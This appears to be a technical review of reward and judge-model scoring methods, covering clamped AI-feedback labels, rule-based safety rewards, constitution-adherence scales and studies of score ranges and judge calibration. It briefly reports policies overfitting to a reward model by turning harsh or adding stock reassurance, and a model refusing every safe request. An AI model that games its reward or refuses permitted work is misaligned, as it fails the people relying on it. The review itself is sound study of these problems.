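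Anthropic used a simpler fix called clamping, which moves any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further, so Anthropic used the narrower range for its main results. Without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses. This may be because labels close to 1 set much larger targets for the reward gap. Under the formula above, the target is 6.9 for a label of 0.999, 1.39 for 0.8, and 0.41 for 0.6.

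Clamping doesn't restore the lost distinctions. If almost every label was close to 0 or 1, almost every clamped label is exactly 0.4 or 0.6, and a close call gets the same label as an obvious one. Clamped labels are then more like hard labels with a small effect than soft labels. Clamping may also have shifted the balance towards helpfulness, because the same reward model learned helpfulness from human labels that Anthropic didn't clamp.

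There is little evidence for these choices. Anthropic compared soft with hard labels, and one clamping range with another, but reports only qualitative impressions of the results. It did measure the finished models, using 10,274 crowdworker comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 snapshots.

The models trained on AI labels were more harmless than those trained on human labels. The version whose judge reasoned first was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version whose judge didn't. But those two versions also used different judges, and only one used clamping, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of clamping.

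The policies could also overfit to the reward model. After too much training, they became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and this seemed to help.

### Safety rules split into yes-or-no questions

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted OpenAI's models to follow much more detailed rules about when to refuse and in what style.

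Mu and colleagues began with the kind of instructions a company gives human raters. On a scale of 1 to 7, a refusal might earn a 7 if it contained a short apology and a statement of inability, lose a point for each fault such as judgmental language, and drop to 1 if it contained disallowed content. They found that language models were more accurate on single, specific questions than on rating a response against a whole set of rules, so they split the rules into propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request".

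A judge answers yes or no to each proposition, and the probability of "yes" becomes a number called a feature. Mu and colleagues also combined the propositions into five classes:

- ideal
- acceptable, with imperfect style
- unacceptable, but logical and without disallowed content
- illogical
- containing disallowed content

They calculated the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescaling the results across the five classes. If an ideal refusal needs an apology (0.90), a clear refusal (0.95) and no judgmental language (0.80), the product is 0.684 before rescaling.

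The full reward for a response $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward from a model trained only on helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is a feature, and $w_i$ is its weight. The features and weights depend on what the rules require. There are 20 features for firm refusals, 23 for the gentler refusals used in conversations about self-harm, and 18 for requests the model should answer.

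To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. Whenever response $a$ should rank above response $b$, the fitting procedure applies the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

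If the better response has a total reward of 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the penalty is 0.4, and the penalty is zero when the better response leads by at least 1. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Mu and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained only for helpfulness and one trained on safety ratings that people gave on the 1–7 scale. Team members judged the models' responses to 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that deserved a refusal, without seeing which model had written each response.

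| Training signal | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a high score requires doing well on both. The rule-based model's lead of 5.4 points over the model trained on human ratings is large compared with the standard errors (0.7 and 1.3), but its lead of 1.3 over the helpfulness-only model could easily be chance. Its safety gain over the helpfulness-only model is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated 95.2% of the rule-based model's responses to these prompts safe, compared with 85.7% for the helpfulness-only model and 98.8% for the model trained on human ratings.

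The two conditions differed in more than the scale, so the result doesn't show that yes-or-no questions work better than a seven-point scale. People did the rating in one condition and a language model did it in the other. The human ratings also passed through a reward model, while the rule-based scores went directly into training. The first model trained on the human ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation because the data had too few examples of bad refusals, which a different scale would not have supplied. Mu and colleagues fixed this by adding refusals by hand, and the table shows the corrected model.

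The judge also has to be capable, even when the rules are split up. On 518 responses researchers labelled by hand, the largest judge got 94% of the propositions right, and the three smaller ones got 75%, 68% and 44%. Policies trained with smaller judges refused more safe requests.

In one experiment, Mu and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with fixed values for the five classes: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for imperfect style, −1/3 for both unacceptable and illogical responses, and −1 for disallowed content. This is in effect a short rating scale with named levels, two of which share a value. They then multiplied every value by 10, which kept the order and relative spacing of the levels the same. On a medium-sized policy, the share of firm refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%, compared with 76.7% for the fitted weights.

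The likely reason is that the policy was also earning a helpfulness reward. That reward can easily outweigh a difference of 2/3 between an ideal refusal and a clumsy one, but a difference of 6.7 is much harder to outweigh. When a developer adds a judge's score to another reward, the numbers assigned to the levels matter even if everyone agrees on their order.

### What comparisons and yes-or-no questions leave out

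Neither method records how badly a response breaks a principle. The probability in a comparison measures how sure the judge is about the order. A judge can be 95% sure that a response with nine unsupported claims is better than one with ten, and equally sure that a careful response is better than a reckless one. A reward model trained on many pairs can recover some of this difference. But each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so the labels never directly show whether the better response to one prompt is any better than the worse response to another.

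With yes-or-no questions, the probability measures how likely it is that a fault is present, not how serious it is. For the principle about guessing, a proposition might be "the response states a guess as fact". A response that gets one minor date wrong in this way could score 0.99, and so could a response that invents every figure. An author can add a proposition about guesses on the main point, and another about guesses that could cause harm. Enough of these propositions start to recreate the levels of a rating scale, although each one is still easier to check than a score of 3 out of 5.

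The methods also handle conflicts between principles differently. Suppose one principle favours a direct answer and another favours admitting uncertainty. Under Anthropic's method, the judge applies only one principle to each pair and gives the pair one label. Similar pairs can therefore get opposing labels, and the reward model learns something in between. How much a concern counts then depends partly on how many of the 16 principles mention it, which the people who wrote them may not have intended. Anthropic reported that drawing from all 16 made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout, though this finding was also qualitative.

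OpenAI's method puts the trade-off into weights that a developer can inspect and change. The method is rigid, though, because an apology or a judgmental remark has the same weight in every request that calls for the same type of response. The class probabilities reduce this rigidity slightly by taking combinations of faults into account. Mu and colleagues also expect difficulty with subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, because explicit rules for them are hard to write. They suggest using rules for the faults that are easy to detect and human preferences for the rest. Later checklist rewards extend the same approach to more kinds of task.

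Both methods work only with a judge whose token probabilities are available. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade political even-handedness from next-token probabilities. When Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader, it had to use the written answers because GPT-5's probabilities weren't available, and it couldn't set an equivalent confidence threshold for the two graders.

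### The scales that developers have published

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations that grade responses against their principles on longer scales. OpenAI uses the 1–7 compliance scale that Guo and Wolfe describe. Anthropic's April system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview included a scale from −3 to +3. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, instead have a single measure, "Misaligned with the constitution", with a maximum of 10.

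| Evaluation | Scale | Published wording |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Wolfe, March 2026 | 1 to 7 | 6 and 7 count as compliant, 1 to 5 as non-compliant |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | −3 to +3 | −3: "clear violation of constitutional intent"; 0: dimension "not engaged", or response "competent but unremarkable"; +3: "complete alignment" |
| Anthropic, July 2026, and Anthropic, September 2026 | Maximum 10, lower is better | "Actions that clearly violate the letter or spirit" of the constitution |

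Guo and Wolfe's post doesn't define the seven levels individually. Their compliance rates are the share of responses that score at least 6 out of 7, so a 5 counts the same as a 1. The outside audit by Ahmed and colleagues also reports percentages, including 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's constitution and 79% for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's specification. Those figures count verdicts of "true", so they aren't comparable with Guo and Wolfe's rates.

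Anthropic's April scale has the most informative wording, though the description covers only the two ends and the middle. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training scored about 1,000 conversations per model on 15 dimensions, such as honesty and harm avoidance. For each dimension, the scoring model received the relevant part of the constitution and brief guidance on applying it.

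The midpoint is a problem because it has two meanings. Suppose a dimension covers absolute prohibitions, and only 50 of 1,000 conversations test them. A model that scores +3 in those 50 and 0 in the rest averages 0.15, while a model that breaks the prohibition all 50 times, scoring −3 each time, averages −0.15. The averages differ by only 0.3 on a scale from −3 to +3, even though one model always respected the prohibition when tested and the other always broke it.

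This may have happened with "hard constraints", the dimension for lines Claude should never cross. *Constitutional Adherence*, an online summary of the system card, reports that every model scored between −0.09 and +0.13 on it. The summary takes this as a sign of well-established baseline behaviour. It could equally mean that few conversations tested those lines, or that the judge considered an ordinary refusal "competent but unremarkable". A separate "not applicable" option would rule out the first of these two alternatives. A clearer rule for scoring routine compliance would address the second, since a model that declines to cross an absolute line has done everything the principle requires.

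The later system cards partly address this, because the judge can decline to score a measure that couldn't possibly apply to a conversation. It still scores most conversations on most measures, including unlikely ones, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. Anthropic therefore warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The definition in the table also doesn't specify what separates a 3 from a 7.

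These are all evaluation scales, not necessarily the ones used in training. Anthropic states that the constitution "plays a crucial role in our training process", and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Neither statement discloses a scale for scoring responses during training. The April system card comes closest to doing so, describing each grader's part of the constitution as "concrete enough to serve as a direct training signal". This means Anthropic could train on such scores, but it doesn't show that Anthropic does so or would use the −3 to +3 scale.

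Some of the training doesn't involve a judge scoring responses. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training on model-written documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, was surprisingly effective against harmful behaviour by AI agents. These texts resemble the ordinary documents a model learns from at the start of its training.

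## Human agreement on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales

Developers have chosen scales as different as 1 to 7 and −3 to +3 for the same kind of grading. Li and colleagues tested whether the range matters by having people and language models score the same items on three scales and measuring how closely the two groups agreed.

### The three-scale experiment

Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six public benchmarks. Every rater scored every item once on each of three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and could use fractions on all of them. The students used the scales in random order, in sessions about a week or more apart. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B, and none of them reasoned before answering.

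Li and colleagues averaged the twelve human scores and the six judge scores separately for each item, then calculated the ICC for absolute agreement between the two sets of averages.

| Benchmark | What raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a statement | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | A decision in a moral dilemma | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
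| SummEval | Summary of a news article | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truth of a factual answer | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended answer | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Across all items, agreement between human and judge scores was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10. The average gap between the scores was also smallest on 0–5, at 11.1% of the scale's width, compared with 11.5% on 0–100 and 12.2% on 0–10. Agreement was highest on 0–5 for four benchmarks, on 0–100 for sentence similarity, and on 0–10 for MT-Bench.

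Not every judge followed the average. Agreement with people was highest on 0–5 for GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek, though GPT-4o's was only 0.006 lower on 0–100. Llama agreed with people equally well on 0–5 and 0–100, and Gemini and Mistral did slightly better on 0–100. Agreement varied much more between judges than between scales. On 0–5, it ranged from 0.596 for Mistral to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

### Weak agreement inside a high average

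The pooled ICC of 0.853 is far higher than the figures for summaries, factual answers and open-ended answers. Pooling raises the ICC because the ICC depends on how much the items differ. A mixture of toxic statements, sentence pairs and polished essays can contain large differences that any rater would notice, and agreement about those differences counts towards the pooled ICC.

On the 0–5 scale, judge and human averages differed by 0.43 points on MT-Bench, the smallest gap for any benchmark, and by 0.51 points on sentence similarity. Yet the ICC was much lower for MT-Bench (0.517) than for sentence similarity (0.905). This is probably because most of the MT-Bench answers were of similar quality, so a gap of 0.43 points was large compared with the differences between them.

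Pooling the items also hid disagreement among the judges. Across all items on the 0–5 scale, the judge panel's reliability was 0.944, almost the same as the 0.957 for people. On summaries alone, it was 0.573 for the judges and 0.930 for people, and on open-ended answers it was 0.632 and 0.899. Part of the gap could come from panel size, since there were twice as many people as judges and averaging more raters raises reliability. But if these figures describe each panel's average, the standard correction for panel size still gives a reliability of 0.87 on summaries for six people, the same number as there were judges.

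The low rows of the table apply to the principle about guessing, since a judge has to read free text and decide which claims are unsupported. Human agreement isn't always a good target there either. One TruthfulQA answer named the author of a quotation, and people gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5 while the judges averaged 0.00. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that the answer depended on a single detail. Many of the students may instead have been unable to check the attribution and chosen a score near the middle, as survey respondents without an opinion often do.

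### People changed scale too

The main result compares human and judge scores given on the same scale, whether 0–5, 0–10 or 0–100. A drop in agreement from one scale to another could therefore come from the judges, the people or both.

Some of the figures point to the people. The judges agreed with one another slightly more on 0–10 (0.950) than on either of the other scales, while people agreed with one another least on it (0.941). Li and colleagues also split the students by gender, with six in each group:

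| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the men | 0.904 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| Agreement among the women | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
| Men's average against the judges | 0.839 | 0.751 | 0.832 |
| Women's average against the judges | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.818 |

The men agreed less with each other on the 0–10 scale than on the other scales, and much less with the judges. Among the women, agreement was only slightly lower on 0–10. Each group had six people, so one or two who used the 0–10 scale unusually could produce this pattern, and it is weak evidence about gender. But it does suggest that much of the poor result for 0–10 came from a few human raters, and that we can learn little from it about how language models handle that range.

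A developer usually has one set of human scores and wants to know which scale to give the judge. To test this, an experiment would hold the human scores fixed, vary only the judge's scale and convert all the scores to a common range. Li and colleagues collected the data for this, since they had three sets of human scores and could compare each with all three sets of judge scores.

Li and colleagues ran one comparison without people, in which each judge scored 5,497 items on all three scales. They converted the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and measured how well each judge agreed with itself across scales. The average ICC was 0.958 for moral decisions and 0.949 for toxicity, but 0.740 for MT-Bench, where Llama reached 0.868 and Mistral only 0.479. This suggests that the scales aren't interchangeable for open-ended answers, but some of the inconsistency may come from random sampling. The judges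 ran at temperature 1, so a judge could give the same answer two different scores on the same scale. Without repeats on a single scale, it's hard to say how much of the inconsistency the change of scale caused.

### Range, number of categories and chance

The experiment allowed fractions, so it doesn't compare six, eleven and 101 categories. A rater who uses one decimal place has 51 possible scores between 0 and 5, which is not so different from the 101 whole numbers between 0 and 100. The only certain difference between the scales was the size of the numbers, so the results don't show that a judge restricted to six whole-number levels would match people better than one restricted to eleven.

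Li and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals for the agreement figures. A rough calculation with Fisher's transformation, the usual approximation for correlations, gives 95% intervals that overlap a lot: about 0.80 to 0.89 for 0–5, 0.74 to 0.85 for 0–10 and 0.79 to 0.88 for 0–100. Intervals for the differences between scales would be narrower, because the items were the same each time, but the gap of 0.013 between 0–5 and 0–100 is still too small to rely on. For MT-Bench alone, with 25 items, the same calculation gives an interval of about 0.2 to 0.8 around the figure of 0.570, so the exception in favour of 0–10 may be chance. MT-Bench was also the only benchmark whose prompt named bands of scores, from "Poor" to "Excellent", which is another reason to give that exception little weight.

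Gemini's agreement with people on 0–100 ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 in a check at four temperatures. That spread, which gives a rough idea of the noise, is six times the pooled gap between 0–5 and 0–100. In the same check, agreement was higher on 0–5 than on 0–10 in all eight combinations of model and temperature. This is weaker evidence against 0–10 than eight independent comparisons would be, because all eight used the same human scores, and an oddity in the students' 0–10 ratings would have appeared in every one.

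The judges are also well behind current models, and a judge that reasons before scoring might use the scales differently. The results support 0–5 only as a reasonable default. It did at least as well as 0–100 overall, but the case against 0–10 depends heavily on data from six people.

### Choosing a scale by agreement among judges

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers compare scales by how well several model judges agree. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersistBench* for a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot misuses what it remembers about a user, for instance by bringing up someone's school years in an answer about their health. They tried rubrics with five to ten points on 30 samples, using DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast as judges.

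| Points on the rubric | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges gave the same score | 40.0% | 34.5% | 33.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Spread between judges, adjusted for scale length | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.096 | 0.088 |

Pulipaka and colleagues chose five points because that rubric did best on both measures. But exact agreement favours short scales, because judges are more likely to match by chance. Three judges picking levels at random would all match 4% of the time with five levels and 1% with ten. A three-point rubric might have had even higher exact agreement, but five points was the shortest scale they tried. The adjusted spread is a fairer comparison, and on that measure the five-point rubric was only slightly better than the seven-point one. Its lead over seven points in exact agreement was two samples out of 30.

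These results don't show which rubric brings judges' scores closest to human scores. DeepSeek-R1, one of the three judges used to choose the rubric, matched human scores least often of six candidates in a separate comparison, at 36%. Pulipaka and colleagues checked their final judge, Kimi-K2-Thinking, against a human annotator, but only on the five-point rubric. For misplaced memories, it gave the same score as the annotator on 54% of 52 responses and came within one level on 88%. Five points is therefore workable for this task, but the check doesn't show that six or seven would be worse.

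They used only three levels, failure, partial success and success, for a different question: whether a chatbot had made proper use of a helpful memory. In a pilot, they found finer distinctions hard to validate. If careful people can't reliably place responses on finer levels, a developer can't tell whether the judge is placing them correctly.

### Reliability from an exam model

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, compared scales with a method that educational testers use to analyse exams. The method treats each response as having a hidden quality $\theta_j$, much as a student has an ability, and treats each version of the judge's prompt as an exam question. The probability that prompt $p$ gives response $j$ a score of at least $k$ is

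$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring $k$ or higher, and $\alpha_p$ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. Each judge scored the responses with the original prompt and with three altered copies, which contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Fitting the model to all four sets of scores gives an estimate $\hat\theta_j$ for each response, with some remaining uncertainty $\sigma_j^2$. The reliability is

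$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \text{mean}(\sigma_j^2)}$$

Seven judges scored chatbot replies from the TopicalChat dataset for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, on scales of three, five and seven points. Averaged over the judges and the three qualities, reliability was 0.80 with three points and 0.93 with either five or seven. This is similar to the results for human raters, where three levels are too few and adding more soon stops helping.

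But the test's baseline is flawed because the original TopicalChat prompt has the judge rate these qualities from 1 to 5, then specifies an output from 1 to 3. Removing that contradiction could account for some of the improvement with five points.

A bigger limitation is that $\rho$ doesn't involve human scores. The four prompts are nearly identical, so a judge that makes the same mistake with all of them looks reliable, and the model counts the mistake as part of the response's quality. On the original scale, reliability for coherence was between 0.79 and 0.86, while the judges' correlations with human coherence ratings were only 0.21 to 0.30. Choi and colleagues compare judges with people elsewhere in the study, but not across the three scale lengths.

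### How the sample changes a reliability figure

Choi and colleagues also consider a model basically unfit for judging if its reliability is below 0.7. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability depends on the responses as well as the judge.

A ratio of this form depends on how much the responses vary in quality as well as on the judge's errors. Suppose a judge's errors have a variance of 0.25. If the true quality of the responses has a variance of 1, reliability is $1/1.25 = 0.8$, and the judge meets the threshold. If the same judge grades responses whose true quality has a variance of only 0.25, reliability falls to $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ and the judge fails, although its errors are no larger.

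Zhu demonstrated the effect with short science answers and ten-item checklists, built so that the correct verdict on every item was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20, a classical reliability coefficient, was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Choi and colleagues used a different statistic, but it also compares variation between responses with variation from error, so the objection applies to it too.

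Choi and colleagues used the same dataset for every scale length, so a change in the sample is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.80 to 0.93. The 0.7 threshold is more sensitive to the sample. Late in training, when a model breaks a principle only occasionally, a developer would be grading responses that are nearly all good, and even an accurate judge could fall below 0.7 on them.

Zhu recommends reporting how varied the sample is alongside any reliability figure, and counting the judge's wrong acceptances separately from its wrong rejections. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. It is therefore a lenient judge, which KR-20 can't show.

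### Judges that rank alike and grade differently

Judges whose scores correlate similarly with human scores can still differ widely in how leniently they grade. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 points above it.

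The table shows four of the judges. Typical error is the root mean square difference from the human score. The last column shows the error left after removing the average offset, which is the square root of the squared typical error minus the squared offset.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Average offset | Typical error | Error without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | 183 | about 180 |
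| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 | 170 | about 160 |
| Nova Lite | 0.47 | −148 | 216 | about 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | 243 | about 153 |

Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the twelve before this correction and the smallest after it, so a developer who chose a judge by raw error would have rejected the one that was most accurate once corrected. The table also shows that moving from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points on the same essays. Someone tracking students over time could have mistaken this for a sharp decline in the students' writing.

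The human scores came from online practice platforms that give no details about the raters, so the model judges may be less harsh than they look. The spread between the judges doesn't depend on the human average. Two trained people marked a set of English essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale. The model judges' averages on those essays were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay topic.

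A developer can correct a judge using a calibration sample, a set of responses that people have scored. Sunkavalli tested how large the sample needs to be by correcting each judge on a few essays and measuring the error on others. Without correction, the typical error averaged 191 points across the twelve judges. Subtracting the average offset reduced it to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line, which can also stretch a judge's range, reduced it to 154 with 100 essays, but the samples were too small to show that this was reliably better. A more flexible correction that matched the whole distribution of scores left a larger error of 178 because it fitted the quirks of the sample.

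With 30 human scores, correction therefore removes most of the error it can fix, but it can fix less than half of the total error. With a pass mark of 600, the uncorrected Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though people had passed them. After correction with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. Scoring each essay several times doesn't help much either, because averaging reduces random variation but not the judge's harshness.

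In the three-scale experiment, changing from the worst scale to the best reduced the average gap between judges and people by 1.1% of the scale's width. In the essay study, calibrating the judges' scores reduced the typical error by 3% to 4% of the scale's width. The comparison is rough because the tasks and error measures differ, but a developer with a small budget for human ratings would probably gain more from calibrating one scale than from testing three. Calibration might also shrink the differences between scales. If judges matched people poorly on 0–10 because one group scored more generously than the other, a fitted line would remove much of the disagreement.

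Calibration depends on the rubric as well as the judge. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score on the Portuguese essays instead of five separate scores, the judges' severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model. Rewording the English rubric changed which judges were harshest. A developer who changes the scale should therefore have the judge score the calibration sample again and refit the correction, even if the principle and the model stay the same.

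## Thirteen numeric ranges for the same judgment

In the three-scale experiment by Li and colleagues, the human raters changed scale along with the judges. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the range of numbers the judge could use and kept the responses, criteria and judge the same.

The judge had to assess a response for correctness, completeness and quality, and return one number between a stated minimum and maximum. The prompt included a reference answer where one existed but didn't explain what any score meant. GPT-5-mini wrote responses to eight benchmarks and then graded them on each range, at low reasoning effort. Sixteen other judges took part only in a smaller test with two ranges.

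To compare scores from different ranges, Kim and colleagues converted each raw score $s$ on a range from $a$ to $b$ to a common scale of 0 to 100:

$$100 \times \frac{s-a}{b-a}$$

They then counted the responses whose converted score differed by more than 10 points from their score on the 0–5 scale. The table combines 2,284 responses from six of the benchmarks. Its last column gives the average converted score on one of them, Arena-Hard, a set of 500 challenging prompts.

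| Range | Moved by more than 10 points | Average on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (reference) | 97.4 |
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 93.3 |
| 0 to 50 | 10.0% | 94.8 |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% | 93.9 |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 93.3 |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% | 97.6 |
| −5 to 2 | 13.8% | 98.0 |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 14.6% | 94.9 |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 94.9 |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% | 94.3 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 16.1% | 94.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 88.3 |
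| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 89.9 |

Across the twelve alternatives to 0–5, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding alone shouldn't produce moves this large on a fine scale such as 0–100, because whole levels on 0–5 are 20 converted points apart and rounding to the nearest one shifts a score by at most 10 points.

Random variation is harder to rule out because, as in the three-scale experiment, Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs on the same range. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), a study of scale direction, does compare the effect of the scale with the judge's repeatability. In Kim and colleagues' results, noise could account for much of the roughly 10% movement on each of the ranges from 0–10 to 0–1000, but it is a less plausible explanation for the 24.0% on 0.74–1.48.

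Movement was more common on the four benchmarks that Kim and colleagues class as judgment-intensive (19.9%) than on the four with checkable answers in mathematics, science and programming (11.8%). The difference depends heavily on how they classified IFEval, which tests whether responses obey explicit instructions. IFEval had the most movement, at 26.0%, but one could reasonably call its answers checkable. Moving it to the checkable group changes the averages to 17.9% for judgment-intensive benchmarks and 14.6% for checkable ones. IFEval is also the benchmark most like grading against a written principle, so its high figure matters here in either group.

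### Width, offset and boundaries

Because the thirteen ranges differ in several ways at once, Kim and colleagues ran a further test on the same six benchmarks, this time measuring how far scores moved from those given on a 0–100 scale. They varied the width by fixing the minimum at 0.74 and raising the maximum. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 16.0% at a width of 0.74 to 13.6% at 1.74 and 9.8% at 4. Widening the range further made almost no difference, with 10.2% at a width of 8 and 9.6% at 15.

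The offset of a range is its position on the number line. The ranges in the next table are all either 1 or 0.74 wide, so readers can compare offsets between ranges of the same width.

| Range | Moved by more than 10 points | Most common raw score | That score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 14.2% | 2.0 (82.1% of responses) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 15.9% | 4.0 (77.0%) | 100 |
| 6 to 7 | 16.0% | 7.0 (77.9%) | 100 |
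| 3.7 to 4.7 | 59.2% | 4.6 (32.9%) | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 81.5% | 7.0 (58.5%) | 80 |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 12.1% | 2.04 (53.1%) | 100 |
| 2.11 to 2.85 | 14.5% | 2.85 (43.8%) | 100 |
| 3.33 to 4.07 | 12.4% | 4.07 (38.9%) | 100 |

Offset alone had little effect on GPT-5-mini. Its results were similar across 1–2, 3–4 and 6–7, and across the three ranges that are 0.74 wide. But shifting 6–7 up by 0.2 raised the share from 16.0% to 81.5%, so the exact position of the boundaries can matter far more than width or offset.

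Shifting the range affects weaker judges more. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) numbered the same five points 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7 and compared small models' coherence scores for news summaries with human scores. The rank correlations, in that order, were 0.38, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.45, 0.47, 0.31 and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-14B, so each model's best range was the other's second worst.

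Models from the same family tended to favour the same numbers, so Fujinuma corrected each judge using a smaller model from its family. The method subtracts a multiple of the smaller model's log probability for each score from the judge's own. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation across the four ranges from 0.39 to 0.44, but it requires both models' token probabilities.

### How a 7 becomes 80 out of 100

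On the range 6–7, a judge that writes 7 has given full marks. If it also writes 7 for a perfect answer on 6.2–7.2, the conversion gives

$$100 \times \frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} = 80$$

The answer loses 20 points even though the judge's assessment of its quality may be the same. The raw scores fit this explanation, since GPT-5-mini gave exactly 7.0 to 58.5% of the responses on this range.

Scores from older judge models also clustered at round numbers. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 graded summaries from 1 to 100, most scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at scores such as 80 and 90.

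But a preference for round numbers doesn't explain why the most common score on the 3.7–4.7 range was 4.6, or why the judge most often gave the exact maximum when that was 2.04, 2.85 or 4.07. The number of decimal places might matter. On a range 1 wide, deducting a tenth or two for a small fault removes 10 or 20 converted points. A maximum written to two decimals may encourage smaller deductions, and deducting one hundredth removes only 1.4 points on a range 0.74 wide. Kim and colleagues didn't test this and don't settle on an explanation.

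*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures a model's number preferences by asking it for random numbers in the scoring range. The same test could show whether GPT-5-mini also favours 4.6 when there is nothing to grade. If it does, its scores of 4.6 would be weak evidence about the responses.

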